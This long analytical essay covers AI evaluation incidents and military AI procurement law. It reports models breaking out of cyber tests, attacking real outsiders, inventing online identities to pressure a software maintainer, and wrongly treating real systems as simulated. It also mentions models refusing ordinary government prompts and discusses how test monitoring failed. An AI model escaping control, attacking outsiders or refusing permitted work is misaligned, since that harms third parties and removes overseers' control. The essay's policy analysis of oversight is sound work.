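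The models' behaviour was also a cause. In July Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (making a model behave as its developer intends). It later withdrew that judgement because it had relied too much on the models' statements that they were in a simulation. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and edited the evidence available to the model. Making it clearer that the internet was real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

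Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise, in which Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Because the targets were simulated, these percentages are weak evidence of how the models would act against real ones. But the difference between the models makes it harder to accept Irregular's view that its incident revealed nothing notable about any particular model. Irregular is responsible for leaving the connection open, although it did not train the models that used it.

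In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, security specialists criticised Irregular's account. The firm did not say how many incidents there were, and argued that the cases were "not materially separate incidents" because they had one underlying cause. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that a shared cause does not turn several incidents into one. He is right, and the distinction matters because each victim needs to know what happened to its own data. Woodward also noted that Irregular's post lacked dates and did not name anyone responsible for the repairs, so outsiders could not check any of it.

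One of the criticisms seems unfair. The Record wrote that Irregular had not said whether the victims had been told, but the post on Irregular's website says the firm "ensured that the affected parties were notified".

### The British institute's own incident

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem in late July. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, a model acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

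In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

About 8% of AISI's runs went wrong, a far higher rate than Irregular reported, but the two figures are not comparable. AISI deliberately connected the exercise to the internet so that models could download tools. Faulty instructions also led some models to conclude that they could not solve the task without going outside its limits. But models also misbehaved in some runs where they had the information they needed.

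AISI designed the exercise, ran the network and decided to allow internet access, so there was no contractor with whom it could dispute the cause. It admitted that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and had not reassessed it quickly enough as models improved. It had no live monitoring designed for the exercise. Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

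AISI's precautions were therefore not clearly better than Irregular's, but it gave a clearly better explanation. It published the number of runs, the models involved and its own mistakes within about a week. It investigated itself, although it said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review. It also did not tell OpenAI until 3 August that GPT-5.6 Sol was involved, which is slow if the same model might be running in another organisation's test.

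### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI could not blame a testing firm for the incident that prompted Anthropic's search, because it ran the evaluations itself. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models escaped during cyber evaluations and compromised the research systems of OpenAI and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible. The test had no direct internet connection, but the models escaped through a previously unknown flaw they found in other software, according to OpenAI (2026).

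Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports. They found that the only customer content the models had accessed was five datasets that appeared connected with hacking tests. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, five days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

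A previously unknown flaw is a better excuse than an open connection, because nobody can simply check for it before a test. But the flaw explains only how the models got out. OpenAI also controlled the monitoring, and the intrusion at Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI later commissioned outside reviews, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research studied the models' behaviour. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that both organisations published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI, and that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

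The table compares the four best-documented cases.

| Models and test | Designed the test | Ran the network | Monitored it | Found the breach | Informed the victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, tested by Irregular | Irregular built the scenarios; Anthropic supplied instructions | Irregular | Nobody effectively; Anthropic generally sampled transcripts afterwards | Anthropic | Anthropic |
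| OpenAI's models, tested by Irregular | Irregular | Irregular | Not stated | Irregular, after Anthropic's warning | Irregular says it ensured this |
| Several developers' models, tested by AISI | AISI | AISI | AISI, through general security monitoring | AISI | AISI, partly through the software platform GitHub |
| OpenAI's models, tested internally | OpenAI, using a benchmark called ExploitGym | OpenAI | OpenAI | Hugging Face | Hugging Face already knew; OpenAI notified others |

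### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC but no testing firm, and reserves the right to add up to 100 more defendants. Victims of the Irregular tests who sued would first have to deal with the rules on liability for contractors, but California can argue that OpenAI controlled the whole test.

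California's first legal claim is that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, partly by assuring the public that its tests were under strict control. Its second is that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", saying that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and often did not follow instructions. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that models had escaped.

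According to California, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents (models that act on their own) more than 80 times during testing. These incidents were not necessarily successful attacks. OpenAI had made 27 of them public by the time of the lawsuit. The state also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

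The complaint also covers an incident on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, in which an agent allegedly escaped during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but the state says the run continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened. If that is true, the delay is worse for OpenAI than the original escape, because detecting an escape is of little use if nobody stops the run.

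OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that all the leading AI developers had found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He said the company had worked extensively and transparently since July to understand the problem. OpenAI also cited its technical report, the independent report it commissioned, its notices to affected organisations and its stronger safeguards.

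The other developers' incidents support OpenAI's complaint that it was singled out, and they may help it argue that its precautions were normal for the industry. But they are not evidence against the claim that OpenAI misled the public about its own tests. The incidents also suggest that precautions can be normal for the industry and still be inadequate.

The nuisance claim raises a harder question, because developers learn that a model is dangerous by testing it. If courts treated every failed test as a nuisance, companies might test less and release models they understood poorly. California says it objects to unsafe testing, and argues that the potential harm of such testing outweighs its social value. A court that agreed would have to decide what safe testing requires while the testers are still writing their standards.

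California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000, though it might count violations differently. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter much more.

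No court has ruled on the allegations, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out.

### Clearer instructions and better records

Since August, Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to run the tests without internet access by default, and to verify this before each test. It also asks testers to confirm that the task can be solved, and to monitor the model continuously so that a run ends if the model goes beyond its limits.

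The instructions must specify what the model may and may not attack. Anthropic wants testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone leaves the connection open, the second statement becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as simulated, while the first remains a valid instruction. Some evidence suggests that clearer limits help. When Anthropic reran Opus 4.7 with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead significantly less often. But models still acted against outsiders even though AISI's instructions had listed several systems as out of bounds, so written limits cannot replace a closed network.

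The developer and the tester also need a written agreement with each other that states whether the test is connected to the internet, who checks this and who must stop a run. Anthropic can enforce its practices by refusing access to its models, but only if it is willing to lose a tester it may need before a release.

Anthropic found the January incident in August because it had kept the transcripts. By contrast, neither EcoHealth nor NIH had copies of the Wuhan laboratory's notebooks when they needed them. Developers and testers should each keep a full set of transcripts, so that neither depends on the other's cooperation. These need careful protection because they contain working attacks and victims' data. In August, 15 state attorneys general directed OpenAI to preserve everything related to the Hugging Face intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*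 (2026).

The model itself is also evidence. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model involved in the Hugging Face incident and restricted access to it. That was better than deleting it, which would have prevented investigators from rerunning tests on it.

### A right to learn about faults later

Irregular's customers needed to know about the fault because their models might have harmed someone and the test results might have been wrong. A model that spends hours attacking the real internet is not doing the test its developer intended. A developer that used the result to decide whether to release the model may need to reconsider that decision.

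Contracts should therefore require a tester that discovers a fault to tell every client whose tests might have been affected, within days and even if the contract has ended. Clients should also have to tell the tester about faults they find, because in this case a client found the fault first. Irregular warned OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic, which shows that firms can do this quickly. They could describe the technical fault without naming the client or the victim, which would address most concerns about confidentiality. The victims should be told at the same time, since they may need to change passwords or warn their own customers.

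### Who pays the tester, and who watches from inside

A testing firm that depends on developers for its income has a reason not to embarrass them. Nothing in the Irregular incidents shows that Irregular softened a test result, but it waited for its customers before explaining its own mistakes, which shows that it felt obliged to consider them. This dependence would be weaker if the industry paid a levy into an independent fund that chose the tester. The fund would need its own technical staff, or it might just pick the cheapest firm.

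Public funding solves only part of the problem. AISI does not need developers' fees, but it relies on developers for early access to models and for permission to switch off the classifiers. A developer that disliked AISI's findings could make the next test more difficult. A legal right of access would protect a tester better than funding alone.

METR's review of the Claude incidents has unusually broad terms. METR can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees can share confidential information with it. The agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree, although Anthropic says it intends to allow as much time as METR considers necessary. Before the review had properly begun, Anthropic discovered the fourth incident while gathering transcripts for it.

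Embedded assessors would work inside a developer all year, as bank supervisors' examiners do at some large banks. They could watch tests as they happened and would not depend on the company to choose which incidents to show them. If California's account of 20 September is correct, an assessor might have saved most of the two hours, but only with the power to end a run. Assessors who spend years alongside a company's staff may also come to share their assumptions. An assessor at Anthropic's offices would not have noticed the open connection at Irregular without a right to inspect contractors too.

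### What state law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish how they use outside parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to disclose the extent to which those parties helped assess each new model. As enacted, the Act does not require them to hire an independent auditor. An earlier California bill would have required annual independent audits from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

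The 2025 Act also makes developers report critical safety incidents to the state, but as enacted it defines these narrowly. Most categories require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, so the Irregular break-ins would probably not have qualified. The Hugging Face incident comes closer to qualifying, because the Act also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls. A duty to report any unauthorised access to an outsider's systems would be simpler to apply and would have covered both incidents.

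Mandatory audits would give outsiders a regular check on developers, but somebody would also have to check the auditors. One model is a 2002 American law on company accounts, which created a separate board to inspect the auditors of public companies and barred them from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. A similar rule for AI could stop a firm from designing a developer's safety tests and then certifying them as adequate. The rule should also require auditors to disclose their own security failures, because a firm that tests dangerous models can cause the same harm as the company that made them.

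## Military AI work done through prime contractors

When Irregular tested Claude, it was working for the AI developer. In military work, the developer is often a subcontractor. A defence ministry hires a prime contractor to build a system, and the prime contractor obtains an AI model for it from the developer. The developer may then know less about what its model is doing than the prime contractor does, and far less than the officers who rely on the model.

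### How a model reaches a defence ministry

Suppose a ministry wants software that finds vehicles in drone video. The prime contractor writes the software, connects it to the ministry's networks and buys access to a model, either from the developer or from a cloud company that resells models along with computing power. This is usually sensible, because the prime contractor already has staff with security clearance and the ministry has a single firm to hold to the contract.

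Claude reached the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, by several routes. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, explains that the department has used Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners since March 2025. Other contractors sold the government products that contained Claude or that they had built with it. In July 2025 the department also made an agreement directly with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million over two years.

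The public can follow only some of these routes. American contract databases normally show the following for unclassified work.

| Link in the chain | What the public can find |
|---|---|
| Ministry to prime contractor | Names, dates, value and a short description, after a delay for defence contracts |
| Prime contractor to first-tier subcontractor | Name, amount and a short description, if the subcontract is above a threshold (for years $30,000) |
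| Subcontractor to lower tiers | Nothing |
| Model bought as part of a cloud subscription | Usually only the cloud company or its reseller |

Prime contractors also do not have to report general supply agreements that serve several contracts, and a subscription to an AI model could count as one. Even a complete entry seldom shows what the customer may do with the product.

### Google and Project Maven

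In April 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to pick out objects such as vehicles in drone footage, because its analysts had more video than they could watch. Google joined that September. The Intercept reported that Google did the work through ECS Federal, a technology services firm in Virginia, an arrangement that made Google's role hard for outsiders to find. Many Google employees learned of Google's role only in early 2018, when colleagues discussed it on an internal mailing list and the news site Gizmodo published the story.

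Google replied that its software flagged images for people to review and was for "non-offensive uses only". That may have described the software accurately, but Google could not guarantee it, because an analyst who finds a vehicle in a video can pass its location to someone planning an air strike.

Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff the contract was worth $9 million. Emails that The Intercept later obtained put Google's share at $15 million over 18 months, and Google's sales staff expected the programme to grow to $250 million a year. In another email, which The New York Times published, a senior Google scientist urged colleagues not to mention AI when they announced the deal. The subcontract helps to explain why outsiders did not know about the work, but it does not explain why Google's own staff were also unaware of it.

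More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to withdraw, and some resigned. In June 2018 Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. Google also published principles that ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance that violated international norms.

Disclosure changed what Google did, but the programme continued. Forbes reported in 2021 that Microsoft and Amazon had since received subcontracts worth about $50 million for similar work. In February 2025 Google removed its pledges on weapons and surveillance, which were less than seven years old and which nobody outside the company could enforce. It argued that companies and democratic governments should work together to support national security. In its current principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, which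 still allows a good deal of military work.

### Tech Inquiry's count of subcontracts

Jack Poulson, a former Google researcher, searched the US government's published contract and subcontract records for the names of large technology companies to see how common such arrangements were. He published the results in *Reports of a Silicon Valley/Military Divide Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2020), a study for Tech Inquiry, the nonprofit he ran. According to NBC News, he found that Microsoft had more than 5,000 subcontracts under military and federal law enforcement contracts since 2016, Amazon more than 350 and Google more than 250.

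These figures are good evidence that the companies regularly supplied the military, even when their names did not appear on the main contracts, but they are poor evidence of what the companies did. A subcontract for office software counts as much as one for a system that analyses drone video, so Microsoft's total does not mean that it did twenty times as much military AI work as Google. The study also relied on what prime contractors had reported and could not cover classified work or lower tiers. The true number of subcontracts was probably higher, though many of those it found may have been trivial.

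### Terms imposed from both ends

A flow-down clause is a contract term that each contractor must also impose on its subcontractors. One standard Pentagon clause makes a contractor report a cyber breach affecting sensitive defence information within 72 hours and preserve images of the affected systems for 90 days. The prime contractor must put the same clause in every subcontract that involves such information. A small software firm may therefore have to report a breach to the Pentagon even if it has no direct contract with the Pentagon.

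The developer writes limits on use into its licence. A prime contractor or reseller that accepts the licence then has to pass those limits on to its subcontractors and the government customer. American procurement rules generally let the government buy commercial software on the terms offered to the public, if those terms are lawful and meet its needs. The contractor or reseller therefore has obligations to both the developer and the customer, and it cannot meet both if the customer requires permission for every lawful use and the developer forbids some of those uses.

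### The dispute over Claude

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let it, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. By January 2026 its policy for the Pentagon's platform partners was looser than its commercial one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, for example, but still prohibited those two uses. On 9 January Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

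That month US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the leader of Venezuela. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that the forces had used Claude through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, a data-analysis company and large defence contractor. No public report establishes what Claude did in the operation. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic added to the court record media reports that identified the Maduro operation as the one in dispute.

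Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said an Anthropic executive, speaking to a software vendor, had questioned Claude's use in an operation. The department counted this against the company. Judge Lin noted that the record did not show whether the executive was worried about reliability, legality or something else. Nobody disputed that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had later told the department that the company did not object to the use.

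This episode matters for any supplier in a chain. Asking what customers do with a dangerous product is normally part of taking responsibility for it, but a supplier that could lose its contracts for asking has a reason to stay ignorant. The department's worry was also fair, because a question from a vendor's leadership during active operations could sound like a warning that the vendor might withdraw its support.

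On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. He said that he would otherwise designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, and on 3 March he formally designated it a risk under two laws. His announcement went much further than the formal designation, and Just Security argued that it exceeded his authority.

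Agencies acted at once. An internal State Department message told staff to "strip them out as a sub", which shows that Anthropic could be part of an agency's work without holding the main contract.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for the company on the first law, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national-security system. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, had given the company no proper chance to respond, and had no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage anything. The day after signing the designation, the department was still negotiating, and Michael had written to Amodei, "I think we are very close here." Judge Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

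On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers interference by "any person". Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions, and it rejected the claim of retaliation. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought this law also required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary.

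The courts also emphasised different kinds of restriction. The usage policy is a contractual promise, and Judge Lin found that Anthropic could not enforce it technically, see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the department had it. Breaching the policy therefore cannot stop a weapon in the middle of an operation, but Anthropic also trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and a refusal can interrupt an operation. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

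Some evidence supported that fear. In 2025 Claude refused certain prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. The department and its cloud providers test each new model before they approve it, so they may catch such refusals, though no test can cover everything an army might ask. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The D.C. Circuit thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

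On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

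Until that changes, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and out of its contractors' work for it. Contractors do not have to remove Claude until a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. But the department has already asked some contractors to certify that they do not use it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to look for indirect uses as well, which means questioning their suppliers. The ban may therefore lead contractors to trace a model through their subcontracts more thoroughly than the public reporting rules required.

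### Who should decide what a model may do

The department's main argument is that military officers answer to an elected president and Congress, whereas nobody elected the managers of an AI company. In Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, the America First Policy Institute argued that a military cannot depend on a critical supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

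There is also a practical argument that a system might contain models from several developers, each with its own list of forbidden uses, and a commander would have to obey all the lists at once. Michael also said that Anthropic had proposed, at a meeting in December 2025, that the department call the company for permission whenever it needed an exception. He described this as giving the company an approval role in operations. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond the usage policy.

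Anthropic's case rests on what it knows about its product. It said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. It also said AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

The developer has useful evidence about whether a model can tell soldiers from civilians, which is a factual question, although the department can run its own tests. A developer has no special expertise on the political question of whether the government should analyse Americans' data on a large scale, but it may still refuse to sell for reasons of conscience. The department's standard of lawfulness also has a gap, since a use can be lawful merely because legislators have not yet considered it.

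Both sides agree on more than their public statements suggest. Judge Lin said it was undisputed that the department could choose another supplier, and Thayer accepted that a company may decline the government's business. The two sides still disagree about what else the government may do to a company that declines.

### Answering for a harmful use

Suppose a prime contractor uses a developer's model to build a system that recommends targets. The model misidentifies an ambulance as a military truck, and a commander approves the strike without knowing how often the model makes such errors. The contractor did not choose the target, and the developer never saw the image.

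The commander is the first person accountable for an attack. Under the law of armed conflict, whoever plans an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, even if software recommended it. How much checking is feasible depends partly on the contractor, which decided what the commander would see. A screen that shows the image and the model's confidence allows a better check than one that shows only a ranked list.

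The contractor should explain its design and its choice of model, although the government-contractor defences could protect it from a lawsuit if the department specified the design. The developer should explain what it knew about the model's errors and whom it told. It would be unfair to hold the developer responsible for a use it could not see, unless it had reason to expect that use and supplied the model anyway. The department has to explain why it approved the system. Under international law, the state is responsible for its armed forces regardless of the contracts' terms.

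Anthropic's proposal of telephone approval would have changed this division, because a developer that approved a particular strike would have both knowledge and control, and would deserve part of the blame if the strike was wrong. By the same reasoning, a department that insists on sole control has little excuse for blaming the developer when a use it chose goes badly.

The customer holds most of the records. Claude Gov assigns each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the system that records them cannot stop the model. A usage limit does little by itself if the developer can neither observe nor enforce it. An inspector general with the right clearance could check the scores and the prompts behind them without giving a private company access to military secrets. Contracts could also require prime contractors to report serious errors and suspected violations of the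 limits to the inspector general, much as they already report cyber breaches.

Congress can also ask contractors for information, but this may have become harder. Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says* carries a notice that Trump has directed federal contractors and subcontractors to notify the White House of such requests and work with it on them. An administration may want to protect secrets and keep its answers consistent, but the directive could also let an administration under scrutiny learn what Congress is asking and influence the reply.

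### The European exclusion

European law leaves most of these questions to individual states. Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities". The exclusion therefore covers a private contractor that builds a targeting system for an army, as well as the army itself.

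The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. Under the Act's recitals, a system sold for both military and civilian purposes must comply, although the army's own use of it remains exempt. If the police later adopt a system built for the army, the Act applies to that use. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, whether or not a contractor is involved.

The EU AI Act excludes military AI because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and its recitals describe international law as the more suitable framework. Rules written for products such as recruitment software would also be poorly suited to the battlefield. The drawback is that an overseer must know what a system is for before knowing whether the Act covers it, and the evidence of its purpose may be classified.

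In *Privacy International* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice held that EU privacy law still applied when a government required telecommunications companies to hand over data for national security. But the wording of the later AI Act makes it harder to argue that the Act covers a military AI contractor merely because it is a private company.

States that have joined the 1977 protocol on the protection of victims of war must determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful before they adopt it. This should include weapons guided by a model bought from an outside developer. States rarely publish these reviews. National courts, auditors and parliamentary defence committees can also investigate, as far as national law gives them access to secret material. To examine a system like the one that misidentified the ambulance, they would need the contractor's design records and the developer's test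 results as well as the ministry's files. A ministry can secure access to all of these by writing it into the prime contract and requiring the prime contractor to include the same term in every supplier's contract.

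## Who counts in law as the developer of an AI model

A defence ministry can specify in its contracts which supplier must hand over test results. For civilian AI, legislatures have begun to impose such duties by statute, and most of these duties fall on whoever counts as the model's developer. The developer is easy to identify when one company trains a model and sells it under its own name, but harder when one company pays for the training, another does it and a third sells the model. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each written a definition, and the same chain of companies can have different developers under different laws.

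### California's definition

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (*Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025) puts its duties on a "frontier developer", defined as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a fragment of text) the model processes. A model with a trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would just exceed the limit. The count includes any later training the developer adds to an existing model.

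Suppose a drug company hires an AI firm to train such a model. The drug company has "initiated the training" in an ordinary sense, but the same sentence of the Act also requires that the person "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power. The two pairs of verbs seem to match, so a developer has either finished training and used the computing power, or begun training and intends to use it. On that reading, "initiated" is meant to cover training runs still in progress, and a client that operates no computers is not a developer. A regulator could reply that a company uses computing power when it pays a contractor to run the machines, much as a company that hires builders can say it has built a warehouse. Both readings are reasonable, and the Act gives no example to settle the matter.

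A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares a controller with it, "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries". A parent company therefore can't avoid the threshold by training its models in a small subsidiary, or by placing a holding company in between. But the Act does not define control, and an ordinary contract between independent companies would rarely amount to it. If the drug company has revenues of $5 billion and the AI firm has $50 million, the AI firm is still not a large developer.

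A frontier developer's size determines most of its duties and whether it can be penalized. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), every frontier developer must publish a basic report when it releases a model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Only large developers must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The Act's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that failed to report an incident would break the law but face no penalty under it.

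Federal sponsors can weaken these duties further, because the Act does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. This exception is reasonable for military secrets, which a state should not be able to make a contractor publish. But the exception is not limited to secrets, so a sponsor's contract can also override the developer's duty to the public on other matters.

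### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now uses nearly the same definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original identified large developers by their spending on computing power, with thresholds of $5 million for a single model and $100 million in total. The amended Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses California's revenue test instead.

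The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, unlike California's law, defines "person". The term includes a joint venture and a "group of persons acting in concert", so companies that train a model together are not exempt merely because they did not set up a company to do it. But the list ends with "any other nongovernmental organization", which suggests that a government body is not a person. If so, a ministry that commissioned a frontier model would not be its developer, however closely it directed the work.

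The Act exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York "to the extent" that they engage in academic research on AI models. If a university trained a model for the drug company, it might claim the exemption because its staff were also publishing papers about the work. The drug company could then say that it had not trained the model.

The version signed in December 2025 dealt with this problem better. If a developer transferred all its intellectual property rights in a model and kept none, the recipient took over the developer's duties. The amended Act has no such rule, so buying a model does not by itself make the buyer its developer. The Act does require a large developer to file a disclosure statement with the state and renew it when ownership of a frontier model changes hands, so the regulator will learn of some sales.

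The disclosure statement must also list everyone who beneficially owns at least 5% of a privately held developer, or did so in the previous five years. For publicly traded companies the threshold is 50%. This would help a regulator identify the owner of a front company, but a sponsor that paid the developer under a contract and held no shares would not appear in the statement.

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's lawmakers also removed the law's coverage of distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. Distillation can take far less than 10^26 operations, so a contractor would not become a frontier developer just by making a small copy of a dangerous model.

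Under another clause, nothing in the Act prevents a large developer from asserting that somebody else may be responsible for a harm. Removing this defence would be unfair to a developer whose model a thief had misused, but the legislature preserved it without requiring the developer to keep the records needed to test it.

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Its duties to publish a safety framework and to hire independent auditors begin a year later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers a person who "trains, or initiates the training of, a frontier model using computing power" above the usual threshold. The phrase "using computing power" describes the training, not the person, so a client that initiated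 the training would find it harder to avoid the definition by arguing that it had used no computers itself. Illinois does not exempt universities.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed in May, also addressed what happens when one company modifies another's model. An unaffiliated company that modified a model would have become the developer of the new version if it met the definition, and the original developer would not have been responsible for that version. The enacted law does not contain this wording, so Illinois, like the other two states, has not settled who counts as the developer of a modified model.

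### The European provider

The EU AI Act assigns duties mainly according to who puts a model on the market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* defines a provider as a company or other body that either develops a general-purpose model or "has" one developed by somebody else, and then releases it in the EU under its own brand. The drug company would be the provider if it released the commissioned model as its own product, even if none of its employees could train a model. This is the clearest of the four rules for outsourced work, because a sponsor that wants the commercial benefit also takes on the legal duties.

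The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before anyone places them on the market. Without this exemption, every university experiment above a certain size could need full legal documentation. But making the rules depend on release is a weakness, because developers test for hacking or weapons skills mostly before release, and a sponsor interested only in the results may never release the model.

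Two other rules narrow the exemption. The European Commission treats a model as on the market if a company uses it internally in processes essential to a service for others, or in ways that affect people's rights. A provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 operations, the level at which the Act presumes "systemic risk", so the Commission may learn of a large commercial model during training. But a sponsor that planned never to release its model could argue that it was not a provider and had no duty to notify.

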